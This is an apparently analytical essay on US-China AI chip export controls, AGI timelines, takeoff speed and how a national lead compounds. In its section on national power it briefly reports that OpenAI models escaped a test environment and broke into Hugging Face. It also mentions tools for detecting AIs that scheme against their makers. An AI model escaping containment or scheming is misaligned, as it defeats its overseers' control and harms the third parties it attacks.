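In January 2026, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and the writer Tal Feldman framed the dispute as a question of whether AI would accelerate toward superintelligence or plateau for an extended period. If superintelligence is achievable, they argued, it will be hard to imitate quickly, and the United States should tighten controls on every part of the chip supply chain. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) accepts their framing but assumes a plateau,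 and argues that the United States then has little reason to give up sales in the world's largest chip market.

The Brookings article bases its argument on the claim that AI progress had stalled by February 2026. The acceleration later that year showed that this was wrong. But AGI could still come late for other reasons, such as a shortage of money or an agreement to wait, in which case the rest of the argument would have to hold without that claim.

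Brookings also doubts that the controls work. DeepSeek and Alibaba built highly capable models despite them, and Zhipu, another Chinese developer, built GLM-5 entirely on Chinese chips. These models are weaker evidence than they seem, because DeepSeek failed to complete a training run on Huawei's chips. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) also reports that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Nvidia Blackwell chips, perhaps in data centers outside China. If that report is right, Chinese companies succeeded largely by getting around the controls, and closing the loopholes would hurt those companies.

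The commercial cost of export controls is harder to dismiss. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a mid-2025 essay in the Cairo Review, puts the cost of disruption to the chip industry at hundreds of billions of dollars and predicts that smaller research budgets will hurt chip companies over the next decade. For now, Nvidia can sell its chips outside China. Nvidia executive Colette Kress said in November that a backlog of orders would protect the company's overall revenue. Losing the Chinese market would matter more if Western demand slowed, and such a slowdown is also one of the more likely reasons AGI would arrive late.

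David Manheim, a policy researcher, argued more broadly in 2025 that efforts to control chip production make little sense on either timeline. If takeoff comes soon, factories already built or under construction will determine who has the chips. If AI instead adds a few percentage points to annual growth, models will spread everywhere long before the extra growth gives any country a decisive advantage, and the countries that use AI best will gain most. Chips are capital, so they tend to move to wherever they earn the most. Manheim compared a ban to a large tax, which smugglers will pay as long as the profits are high enough.

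He added that cheap power could make up for poor chips: a chip a quarter as efficient would still be competitive for running models if electricity cost less than a quarter as much. That is true only if electricity is the main cost. In the Texas example that one of Dean's readers worked out, the chip costs about five times as much as the solar panels and batteries that power it.

Grunewald's reply was mostly about lithography. SMEE, founded 23 years earlier to make Chinese lithography machines, had almost no market share and had not produced an immersion DUV machine. He expected China to lack EUV machines for at least another five years and plausibly well into the 2030s, so controls adopted in 2025 could still limit Chinese compute in the 2030s or even the 2040s. In the meantime, he expected China to make decent AI chips, but fewer of them and at a higher cost.

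He also argued that renting chips is a poor substitute for owning them. A renter has less control over how the cluster is set up, and the American government can cut off access. In a conflict, a government can seize the data centers on its own territory. The other specialist thought that controls could leak and still work, as sanctions on Russian oil had. Russia kept selling oil, but at $15 to $20 a barrel below the benchmark price. If the United States had ten times as much compute as China, it could run ten times as many AI agents, even if the two countries' models were equally good.

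Manheim accepted Grunewald's estimates of the delays and agreed that rented compute is less interchangeable with owned compute than he had assumed. He also accepted that the place of manufacture matters more than he had thought, because a buyer can't reliably check a finished chip for backdoors. He concluded that export controls probably matter, though he still doubted that policies to move chip production would. He still believed that Chinese investment would swamp Western production if takeoff came after 2035. If AGI was very close, he thought the countries needed to cooperate to keep control of it, and that fights over hardware would make cooperation harder.

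Grunewald doubted that China would outspend the West. He cited an industry forecast that China would spend $38 billion on chipmaking equipment in 2025, compared with about $70 billion for the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan combined. The other specialist was closer to Manheim and thought China could probably catch up significantly after 2035, though probably not before. The lithography forecasts put Chinese EUV in volume only in the late 2030s, which supports Grunewald's view.

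It is unclear how much export controls speed up China's own chip industry, and the effect probably differs between chips and the machines that make them. China was subsidizing chipmaking long before 2022, and its government has turned away American AI chips even when Washington was willing to sell them, so selling more chips would probably not slow the Chinese effort much. A ban on imported machines, however, gives Chinese toolmakers the customers and factory data they have lacked. Machine controls therefore do the most to hold China back in the 2030s, but they are also the most likely to help it build replacements.

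### A calculation with made-up numbers

The verdict on each control depends on the probability of AGI before about 2032, when machine restrictions adopted now would begin to affect Chinese models. Call that probability *p*. If a policy is worth *B* when AGI comes before 2032 and *A* when it comes later, its expected value is

*p* × *B* + (1 − *p*) × *A*

The values below are invented and in arbitrary units. Both sides agree that if AGI comes early, a chip ban helps a lot and a machine ban helps only a little. If AGI comes late, critics expect both bans to do net harm, because American companies lose a market and Chinese suppliers grow stronger. Defenders expect a machine ban to be very useful and a chip ban slightly useful.

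| Policy | AGI before 2032 | AGI later, critics' view | AGI later, defenders' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip ban | +10 | −4 | +1 |
| Machine ban | +1 | −4 | +6 |

These are the expected values at three probabilities:

| Probability of AGI before 2032 | Chip ban, critics | Machine ban, critics | Chip ban, defenders | Machine ban, defenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −1.2 | −3.0 | +2.8 | +5.0 |
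| 50% | +3.0 | −1.5 | +5.5 | +3.5 |
| 80% | +7.2 | 0 | +8.2 | +2.0 |

A chip ban is worthwhile on the critics' own values once the probability of an early AGI passes 29 percent. The AI Futures Project's forecasters gave AI that matches top experts a 35 to 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028 if nobody deliberately slows down. Anyone who believes that forecast should support the chip ban, even if they accept everything the critics claim about a late AGI. The machine ban is worthwhile on the critics' values only if the probability is above 80 percent. The disagreement about machines is about what happens in the 2030s, and a better AGI forecast would do little to resolve it.

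Governments have to decide on export controls without knowing when AGI will arrive. If it arrives in 2037, the United States and China will probably reach it after a decade of controls that Washington adopted partly because it feared AGI could arrive in 2028.

### What Washington believed about AGI

Beliefs about AI progress influenced the controls from the beginning. Chris Miller, a historian of the chip industry quoted by Brookings, says "the real cause" of the October 2022 rules was the National Security Council's conclusion that advanced chips would drive progress in AI. Officials were thinking about scaling laws, the finding that models improve predictably with more data, parameters and computing time. They could believe this without predicting when AGI would arrive.

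The Cairo Review gives AGI a larger role, tracing the policy to researchers who wanted to govern AI through compute and worried at first about misuse by anyone. It argues that around 2021 and 2022 their concern narrowed to China, which might misuse AI or reach AGI first. The essay opposes the controls and doesn't show which officials held this view in 2022. The link to superintelligence is clearer after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Brookings says the idea that a delay of a few years could give American companies a permanent advantage led to the tighter rules of 2023 and the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have required licenses for advanced chips worldwide.

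The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. Its policy on direct sales kept changing. Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* recounts that the administration halted sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, in April 2025 and allowed them again three months later. In December 2025 it agreed to license the H200, a much better chip though well behind Nvidia's newest. Sales to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers, buyers had to pass checks meant to prevent military use, and the US government took 25 percent of the price. Sullivan told the New York Times that "we are literally handing away our advantage."

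The argument from long timelines seems to have followed this decision more than caused it. Brookings published its version two months later. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, had negotiated the arrangement with President Trump. He argued publicly that giving up the Chinese market would harm the American technology industry, an argument that doesn't depend on when AGI arrives.

### Beijing turns away American chips

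The licenses produced few sales at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong, according to *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026). Yet Kessler had pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

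Much of the resistance came from China, which by August was issuing its own import licenses case by case. The United States is thought to have licensed up to 100,000 chips for each company, and most of them had to stay outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, thinks Beijing is turning down better Nvidia chips so that Chinese companies will buy domestic ones (Technopolis News).

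Sales then rose briefly. Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). At about $20,000 each, that would be 120,000 chips, with roughly a seventh of the compute that Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce in the whole year. Nvidia stopped shipping them in November.

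This record counts against the hope that American sales would keep China dependent. Beijing let in enough foreign chips to ease a shortage and reserved most of the demand for domestic suppliers. It will probably do the same in the 2030s, when Chinese chips should be better and the shortage less severe. Granting or refusing chip sales would then give Washington less leverage each year, whatever it decided in 2026.

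### The rules at the end of 2026

American policy tightened abruptly in November. Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who used to run Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Tang (2026) reports in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that Trump suggested the Commerce Department may have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" in relations with China. The following Monday, November 16, the administration issued its rule on remote access.

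The rule targets the rented chips that earlier controls missed. As Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains, a supplier needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100 chips, a tiny fraction of those in the largest American clusters. The rule also counts linked data centers together, so a company can't avoid it by splitting a large cluster among several sites. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses too, with an exception for American companies operating there.

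Rented chips seem to have mattered far more than direct sales. The investment bank Jefferies, cited by Technopolis News, expects the rule to cost Nvidia's data center business $44 billion to $62 billion next year. Even if Nvidia had kept selling China $2.4 billion of chips every quarter, direct sales would have brought in less than $10 billion a year.

The announcement also showed that talk of superintelligence had spread in government. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) calls the hardware "super intelligence (SI) chips". It gives no date for superintelligence, so the phrase isn't evidence that the administration has adopted a short timeline.

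Congress may soon add three chip laws, but had not passed them as of December 5. On December 3, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) relayed a report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, supported a set of chip bills that committee members want in the annual defense bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose approval was needed.

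- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require ways to detect whether exported chips have been diverted, such as location tracking or inspections.
- The MATCH Act would restrict the sale and servicing of chipmaking equipment and give allies 150 days to align their own rules. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China.

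These bills suit different timelines. If the Overwatch Act takes effect around the new year, its guaranteed ban runs only to mid-2028, which covers the dates in *AI 2027* but none of the 2030s. The Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require the security mechanisms. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that some of its deadlines are longer than her AI timelines. The MATCH Act is mainly useful if AGI arrives late. On Grunewald's estimates, its full effect on Chinese models would come around 2032, though limits on servicing could have an effect earlier because machines already in China need parts and repairs.

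To affect a crisis in the mid-2030s, the controls would have to survive the presidential elections of 2028 and 2032. Morrison Foerster sees a clear trend toward tighter rules since 2022, though it has moved "in fits and starts". Reversals matter more for chipmaking machines than for chips. A new administration can change the chip rules and see results within a few years, but a single year of permissive machine sales could give Chinese factories equipment that they would use for a decade, as the imports of 2021 to 2024 already show. A law is harder to reverse than a regulation, which is the best argument for the MATCH Act if AGI is far away.

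### Rare earths and China's own export controls

China has leverage too. It refines most of the world's rare earths, metals used in the magnets of electric cars, missiles and industrial machinery. By May 2025 it had responded to American chip controls and tariffs by restricting these metals and other critical minerals. The Cairo Review predicted that electric vehicle makers would face production stoppages in the short term, and that rebuilding entire supply chains in the West would later be expensive.

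China's leverage over rare earths has already changed American policy. In October 2025 China announced much broader controls on rare earths. Within weeks it suspended them for a year under a trade truce, and the United States suspended a new rule extending its export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

The United States and China have kept their truce without resolving the dispute. Trump and Xi agreed to maintain it when they met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) describes AI chips and export controls as still unresolved, and EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) reports no new agreement on rare earths either. China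 has also objected to the bills in Congress. Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026) reports that China called them a threat to global supply chains when lawmakers first added them to the defense bill in July.

China is now preparing export controls on AI itself. On October 16, 2026, it proposed restrictions on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft covers deploying restricted models overseas but lets foreigners use them through websites, apps and APIs. The draft also exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and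 the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

These AI controls give China little leverage today, because American companies have better models and foreigners can already download many Chinese ones. They would matter more if China led. In the slow branch of Dean's scenario, every deployed copy of a model can pass on what it learns. A rule that keeps the best models in Chinese data centers would then protect China's lead much as American chip controls protect America's lead now.

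Restrictions on rare earth exports do damage faster than chip controls. A car factory cut off from rare earth magnets stops within weeks or months, while a Chinese AI company that loses access to new chips can keep training on the ones it has. China could therefore do more damage in a crisis that lasts a few months, which limits how far Washington can tighten its controls at any one time.

Over ten years, the American position is probably stronger. Rare earth deposits exist in many countries and the refining methods are old. Replacing Chinese supply mostly takes money, permits, years of construction and a willingness to pay more than China charges. Replacing ASML's EUV machines is much harder and will probably take China until the late 2030s. A serious Western effort started now could have its own refineries well before then. But China can cut its prices whenever new mines threaten its market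 share, and private investors know this. Without subsidies or guaranteed purchases, Western governments could enter the 2030s still dependent on Chinese metals while their lead in chips shrinks.

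## What a slower takeoff does to a lead

Chip factories and export controls help determine who is ahead when AGI arrives, and by how much. The value of that lead depends on how quickly superintelligence follows. A country that starts four months behind may never catch up if takeoff lasts a few months, but the same gap may hardly matter if takeoff lasts several years.

### A late arrival can still bring a fast takeoff

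AGI that arrives late won't necessarily arrive gradually. In the fast branch of Dean's scenario, takeoff begins in 2033 and lasts about eight months. In the AI Futures Project's model, however, late arrival tends to go with slow takeoff. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* instead links slow takeoff to early arrival, arguing that the handful of labs now at the frontier could agree to go slowly more easily than a larger number could later. Both could be right, because that argument is about a takeoff that people choose to slow down, while the AI Futures Project's model is about the technology.

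In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues narrowed the range of likely takeoff speeds from both ends. In their earlier model, a company benefited from a better algorithm immediately. In reality it has to train a new AI system first, and including this delay made very fast takeoffs less likely. The model still leaves out AI that automates chip design and production. Halstead thinks including it would make it quite unlikely that AI takes more than five years to get from automated coding to matching top experts. Neither adjustment depends much on whether takeoff starts in 2028 or 2038.

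Even a "slow" takeoff could feel fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* describes researcher Tom Davidson's model of continuous progress, in which AI goes from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years. Significantly superhuman AI follows within another year, so the whole change fits into one US presidential term.

### A four-month lead at three speeds

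A lead in calendar time becomes a lead in capability through a simple product:

capability gap = lead × speed-up of research

The gap is measured in months of progress at the pace researchers would make without help from AI. Four months is a realistic starting lead, because China was roughly that far behind in August 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. Lifland and colleagues suspect the true gap was larger, because a four-month gap would mean a Chinese company already had a model about as good as Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

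The faster AI progresses, the more progress a four-month lead represents. At 1.7 times the ordinary pace, the AI Futures Project's estimate for November 2026, it equals almost seven months of ordinary progress. AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* gives a 25-fold pace for a superhuman AI researcher, which would make the same lead equal to 100 months of ordinary progress, or over eight years.

Eight years may not be enough to dominate a rival. Aschenbrenner's example of a decisive lead was the Gulf War, where the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. A four-month lead would match that only if research went 60 to 90 times as fast as normal. In *AI 2027*, research reaches such speeds only after the superhuman AI researcher is developed. The comparison also overstates the leader's advantage, because a country eight years ahead in algorithms would still have to build better weapons.

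Multiplying a lead by the speed-up gives the exact amount of progress only if the speed-up stays constant. In the race ending of *AI 2027*, the speed-up rises from 25 to 250 between August and November 2027. Multiplying a three-month lead by the final speed-up gives more than 62 years of progress. But if the speed-up rose exponentially, it averaged about 98 over those months, and the lead amounted to only about 24 years of progress.

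Such large speed-ups may also be impossible. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* points out that the scenario's own estimates imply well over a century of work to reach superintelligence without AI tools or more compute. Under Amdahl's law, the parts of a job that can't be sped up limit how much faster the whole job can go. If 4 percent of AI research has to go at the ordinary pace, the total speed-up cannot exceed 25-fold, however fast the rest becomes.

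Compute for experiments is the most likely bottleneck. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* works out what a 2,500-fold speed-up might take: choosing experiments 10 times as well, learning 5 times as much from each, avoiding the bugs that waste half of them, and running each on a twenty-fifth of the compute. Any one of these would be a remarkable achievement. In the simple model Cotra used, where labor and compute matter equally, even a 25-fold speed-up without extra compute would require 625 times as much labor.

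Theft can shrink the gap suddenly, but how much depends on what the follower steals. A follower that steals a model's weights matches that model at once, while one that steals the training recipe still has to train its own. If a training run takes the leader two months, a follower with a third as much compute needs about six. It would finish four months later even if its spies delivered the recipe on the day the leader started. Imitation involves a similar delay, plus the time needed to rediscover the method.

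### Kokotajlo's argument and his correction

In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a soft takeoff, roughly "like the Industrial Revolution but 10x-100x faster". He thought that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year technological lead would probably have been enough to dominate the world. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the required lead shrinks to between 0.3 and 3 years. Technology companies often have leads of that size, so one might only have to keep its lead for a few years.

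No country managed to keep its technology secret during the Industrial Revolution. Kokotajlo attributed this to spies having decades to work and a whole economy to steal from. He argued that a single AI company would have to keep its secrets for only a few years or even months.

*Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (decisive strategic advantage) retracts the original post's main argument because it confused a lead measured in ideas with a lead measured in time. If a company has 36 secret ideas and its rival discovers one a month, the company is three years ahead. If general progress then lets the rival discover ten a month, the company's lead shrinks to less than four months, even though it still has 36 secret ideas.

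Kokotajlo compares the companies to two identical cars that enter a highway ramp three seconds apart. If every project keeps all its ideas to itself, the distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If 90 percent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind were pushing both cars. The distance between them grows only slightly, and the lead in seconds shrinks a lot.

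So the effect of faster research on a four-month lead depends on who gets the speed-up. The table shows the two extremes. In the first, each country speeds up only when its own AI reaches the required level. In the second, both speed up at the same time, for instance because they use the same public tools.

| Speed-up | Each side has to earn it: capability gap | Both sides share it: remaining lead |
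|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months of ordinary progress | 4 months |
| 1.7 | almost 7 months | 2.4 months |
| 25 | over 8 years | 5 days |

Reality will be somewhere between these extremes. Companies publish some research and sell access to their models, but they try to keep their best training methods and newest internal models to themselves. When the leader keeps its best AI researcher for its own use, reality is closer to the first extreme.

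One reader of the review thought that leaks and spying might not speed up as much as technology does, which would make it easier to accumulate secrets. Kokotajlo agreed and thought a decisive advantage was probably more likely than in past accelerations, though he was unsure whether this effect could overcome the automatic shrinking of leads. Another reader asked whether the ability to dominate depends on the lead in ideas instead of the lead in time. Kokotajlo said "maybe" and admitted that his model was "a bit janky". A third reader expected different projects to lead in different fields, since each field has its own easy discoveries. A project might therefore have an overwhelming advantage in one important capability without being ahead in everything.

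The most relevant reply for the United States and China came from Paul Christiano, the AI safety researcher whose picture of a soft takeoff Kokotajlo had borrowed. Christiano doubted that a company could pull this far ahead. But he agreed that a major power could get far enough ahead to win a war easily, and that this would take less and less time as progress accelerated. A state starts with a large share of the world's economy and research, so it depends less on what everyone else discovers. Kokotajlo guessed that even a company could probably get far enough ahead if it did 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. American companies together may well do more than that, but they compete with each other and don't pool their secrets.

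### When an early lead feeds itself

Kokotajlo's model leaves out money and factories. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), adds them. A country has a decisive economic advantage when its early lead in AI keeps widening the income gap until the follower can no longer restore the balance in time to matter. This advantage doesn't by itself let the leader coerce anyone.

The model follows two economies and tracks the gaps between them in AI quality, deployment and hardware. When chips are plentiful and the initial head start is over, two equations determine what happens:

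yearly change in quality gap = *a* × quality gap + *b* × deployment gap

yearly change in deployment gap = *c* × quality gap + *d* × deployment gap

The numbers *a* and *d* are negative if a gap tends to close by itself, as ideas spread and the leader's market fills up. The number *b* measures how much AI improves through use, and *c* measures how much use grows as AI improves. The lead fades if *a* + *d* is negative and *a* × *d* is greater than *b* × *c*.

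In one of Sytsma's examples, *a* and *d* are both −0.25, so each gap on its own would halve in under three years. Use and quality barely reinforce each other (*b* is 0.05 and *c* is 0.1), and the lead disappears. In another, *a* and *d* are −0.2 but *b* and *c* are both 0.9. Because *b* × *c* (0.81) exceeds *a* × *d* (0.04), the lead grows even though each gap would close on its own.

In this model, a lead can build on itself in three ways. Better AI can directly speed up the next improvement, which makes *a* positive. Use and quality can reinforce each other, as in the second example. Or the leader can spend its extra income on hardware, which allows more deployment and more learning. A chip shortage slows the leader, but it can protect the lead if the leader can afford to build chip factories and data centers faster.

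Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with head starts of 3 to 24 months. The lead faded in only about 20 percent of them, and the length of the head start hardly changed this share. A longer head start mostly made the gaps larger. With a 3-month head start, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years in 39 to 46 percent of runs, depending on how quickly investment responded. With a 24-month head start, this happened in 58 to 62 percent of runs.

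These percentages depend on the model's assumptions and are not probabilities. The value of *a* was drawn evenly from −0.3 to 0.5, so the quality gap was assumed to feed itself in five-eighths of the runs. The model also assumes that AI can fully replace human labor and that its builders can keep it under control. The model is more useful for comparing mechanisms. Of the runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96 percent had a self-feeding quality gap, and these took about ten years on average. Nearly all the others depended on reinvestment in hardware and took longer. Only two runs reached that gap through use and quality alone, because hardware soon limited the growth of deployment.

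The slower mechanisms are also easier to stop. Sytsma tested what happens if the follower acts once the leader's income is five times its own. One policy combined tight controls on advanced chips with limits on the leader's ability to build more hardware. At medium strength, it prevented a 100-fold gap in 68 percent of runs without a self-feeding quality gap, but in only 6 percent of runs with one. A milder policy of keeping the leader's AI out of other markets prevented the 100-fold gap in 15 percent of runs without a self-feeding quality gap and in less than 1 percent of runs with one.

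In the model, the country that is behind uses chip controls against the leader, but today the United States uses them while it is ahead. If China pulls ahead in a slow takeoff during the late 2030s, Washington could use them as the model describes, but only if Chinese chipmakers still need something that America or its allies supply.

### Does a slow takeoff favor China?

Dean attributes the two endings of *A 2032 Takeoff Story* to takeoff speed, arguing that a fast takeoff tends to favor the United States and a slow one tends to favor China. The argument depends on who starts with more compute, how long China has to catch up, who collects more data from deployed AI, who has more researchers, and how much time there is for alignment work. Some of these premises are stronger than others.

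For now, the United States has about seven times as much compute as China. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion* explains why the compute a country starts with could be decisive. AI might become dramatically more capable through better software on existing chips, without waiting for new factories. A fast takeoff of this kind would favor whoever has the most compute when it starts. If it starts in about 2040, when China could be close to parity, neither country would be the obvious favorite.

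China's time to catch up comes mostly from late arrival. In Dean's story, Western chip output is only twice China's in 2031, before takeoff begins. China then gains about 25 percent a year on the West, and at that rate a takeoff of two and a half years closes a gap of less than twofold. If takeoff began today with a sevenfold gap, the United States would still have four times as much compute at the end. The two conditions together give a different picture from Dean's:

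| | Fast takeoff | Slow takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| Starts around 2030 | Favors the United States strongly | Still favors the United States |
| Starts around 2040 | No clear favorite | Favors China if it keeps growing faster |

China could gain faster than this during takeoff if robots built its chip factories, but that would require an even larger industrial boom than Dean's. His growth rates already account for a huge robot workforce.

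The premise about deployment data is weaker. When AI learns on the job, the country that uses it most widely should see its AI improve fastest, and Dean expects China to have five times as many robots. But by Dean's account, American companies have more data from AI agents doing office work and coding, while China has more from robots. The AIs lack research taste in early 2034, and they acquire it by working inside AI companies. They would learn little about choosing experiments from hundreds of millions of robots moving boxes and installing solar panels. The robots would help China more by building data centers, which fits Sytsma's finding that learning from use rarely produces extreme dominance without investment in hardware.

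Dean also gives China five times as many researchers, or twice as many after adjusting for quality. The extra researchers would help while AIs are still learning research taste from human colleagues. In the slow branch, that stage lasts from early 2033, when coding is automated, to late 2034, when China's AIs reach the level of the best humans. After that the advantage mostly disappears. Forethought expects that soon after AI can do all AI research, companies will be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are human ones today. The number of researchers a country has then depends on how many chips it has to run them.

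The alignment premise is true in general, but it explains little of the difference between Dean's endings, because both sides spend about two months on alignment just before training their superintelligence. The American company has switched to new "brain-like" algorithms, while China can still use older safety research, including mature tools for detecting AIs that scheme against their makers. A slow takeoff that switched to a new kind of AI at the last moment would lose much of the benefit of earlier safety research.

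Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that if American models reach superintelligence one to two years before Chinese ones, China's advantage in humanoid robots and drones will no longer look impressive. This is plausible for a lead of that length, but for a four-month lead it requires either a very fast takeoff or a superintelligence that can do something decisive before China has its own.

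A national lead is therefore most likely to last if the leader does a large share of the research itself, retains its best AI researchers, keeps its training recipes secret, and has enough extra compute that a thief can't quickly repeat its training runs. The United States has the compute today, but it is weaker on secrecy, and its compute advantage would erode if AGI arrived late.

### A larger cast and a less urgent choice

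*AI 2027* can focus on two companies because its takeoff leaves everyone else far behind. In a slower takeoff, more companies stay close to the frontier. Even in Dean's fast branch, two other American companies automate coding only two months after the leader. At a speed-up of 1.7, those two months equal about 3.4 months of ordinary progress, so all three companies would have similar AI, and the best Chinese companies might not be far behind. Neither government could then decide the outcome by controlling a single company. A pause would also be harder to negotiate, because more companies would have to obey it.

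A slower takeoff makes the central decision in *AI 2027*, whether to pause and investigate the model, easier. With research going 25 times as fast as normal, OpenBrain would lose about four years of normal progress by pausing for two months. At 1.7 times normal speed, it would lose less than three and a half months, so it could pause and still expect to be competitive afterwards. Officials would also find it harder to argue that one final push will settle the contest, since the winner would have only slightly better AI and would still have to build the factories, weapons and data centers to use it.

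A slower takeoff also gives more warning. In Davidson's model, AI becomes able to do a fifth of all jobs about three years before it can do the rest. Sytsma recommends watching how quickly companies deploy AI, how much of their income they reinvest in hardware, and how much AI improves through use. These measures would show whether a lead was starting to reinforce itself, which comparing the two countries' best models can't show. In the simulations, acting early usually worked better than acting forcefully later.

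The warning may not cover the most dangerous period. Most of the time in Dean's slow branch passes before AI has automated all AI research. Until then, a four-month gap between the two countries could stay almost harmless, and both governments might get used to it. Once research speeds up sharply, the same gap could equal years of progress at the earlier pace, and the governments would have much less time to respond.

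## Industry, energy and adoption over a decade

If AGI is ten years away, the United States and China will spend those years adopting less capable AI in offices, factories and armed forces. How well each country does this could matter more than which one trains the best model, because a country that gets a technology later can still benefit more from it.

Suppose one country has a new kind of AI a year before its rival but needs 15 years to bring it into every workplace that could use it, while the rival needs 10. If both adopt it at a steady rate, the rival catches up three years after the AI first appears, when each country uses it in a fifth of those workplaces. If the head start is four months, the rival catches up one year after the AI first appears. But if the leader reaches superintelligence within months, as in *AI 2027*, the rival's faster adoption comes too late to help.

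The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in the 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that adoption decided earlier rivalries. He thinks technologies with many uses, such as electricity and computers, raise productivity over decades as one industry after another adopts them, so the country that spreads them most widely wins. The more common view is that a country rises by dominating the newest industry and keeping the profits. Germany led the world in chemicals around 1900, but the United States became the leading economy, which Ding attributes to the spread of machine tools and interchangeable parts through American industry. Japan led in consumer electronics in the 1980s but did not overtake the United States, where computers spread more widely. In both cases, Ding gives much of the credit to America's large supply of ordinary engineers.

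Ding has also argued that China is better at producing new technology than at spreading it through its economy, so the theory doesn't automatically favor China.

It may also fit AGI less well than it fits the years before AGI. People had to learn to use machine tools and computers, which took decades. AGI could do much of engineers' work itself, such as rewriting a company's software to use AGI. Adoption would still require chips, electricity, machines and legal permission, but the shortage of skilled people would matter much less.

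### Five ways AGI could affect national power

*Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), assumes that AGI exists or soon will, and examines what a country would gain from it. CNAS argues that AGI makes its owner richer or stronger only if it can do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and that sometimes it won't. It proposes five mechanisms by which AGI could shift power between the United States and China, each of which could fail.

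A RAND model covering 2025 to 2045 suggests that embracing AI agents could raise annual economic growth by 3.8 percentage points. If an economy that would have grown 2 percent a year got that boost for ten years, it would end up about 44 percent larger than it would have been otherwise. But the country that builds the best AI may not grow fastest. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the gains to depend as much on labor markets, public finances and whether displaced workers can keep spending as on the technology itself.

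AGI could also give a country influence over the information people see. China has an early advantage in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chinese models made up 41 percent of 2025 downloads on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and American models 31 percent, according to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a report by the China-focused research firm Rhodium Group. Rhodium doubts that this influence will last by itself, since companies can easily switch models and many already use several.

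Military power is the third mechanism. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* expects AGI to make better and faster decisions than people, but argues that political and military realities would make it less revolutionary than it sounds. The best counterexample so far is hacking. Anthropic's Mythos can find and exploit unknown software flaws at scale, and Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security company 360, says it leaves China under "one-way transparency", in which the United States can see China's weaknesses but not the reverse. This advantage came directly from having the best model. But Rhodium expected China to have a similar model within months, and armies adopt new weapons more slowly than hackers adopt new software.

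The fourth mechanism, loss of control, could hurt the country that built the AGI, its rival or both. A minor incident in 2026 shows how an accident with one country's AI can help the other by advertising its models. OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. The company tried to use commercial models in its response, but their safety guardrails blocked the requests, so it contained the attack with an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu. A serious loss of control might damage both countries so much that neither gains anything.

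The last mechanism is political. CNAS recommends programs to cushion AGI's effects on society because it is concerned about cohesion at home and abroad. This mechanism can work against the first, since the country that adopts AI fastest may also have the most people out of work. A slower transition gives governments more time to retrain workers and change taxes, and opposition more time to organize.

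### What each country brings to a long contest

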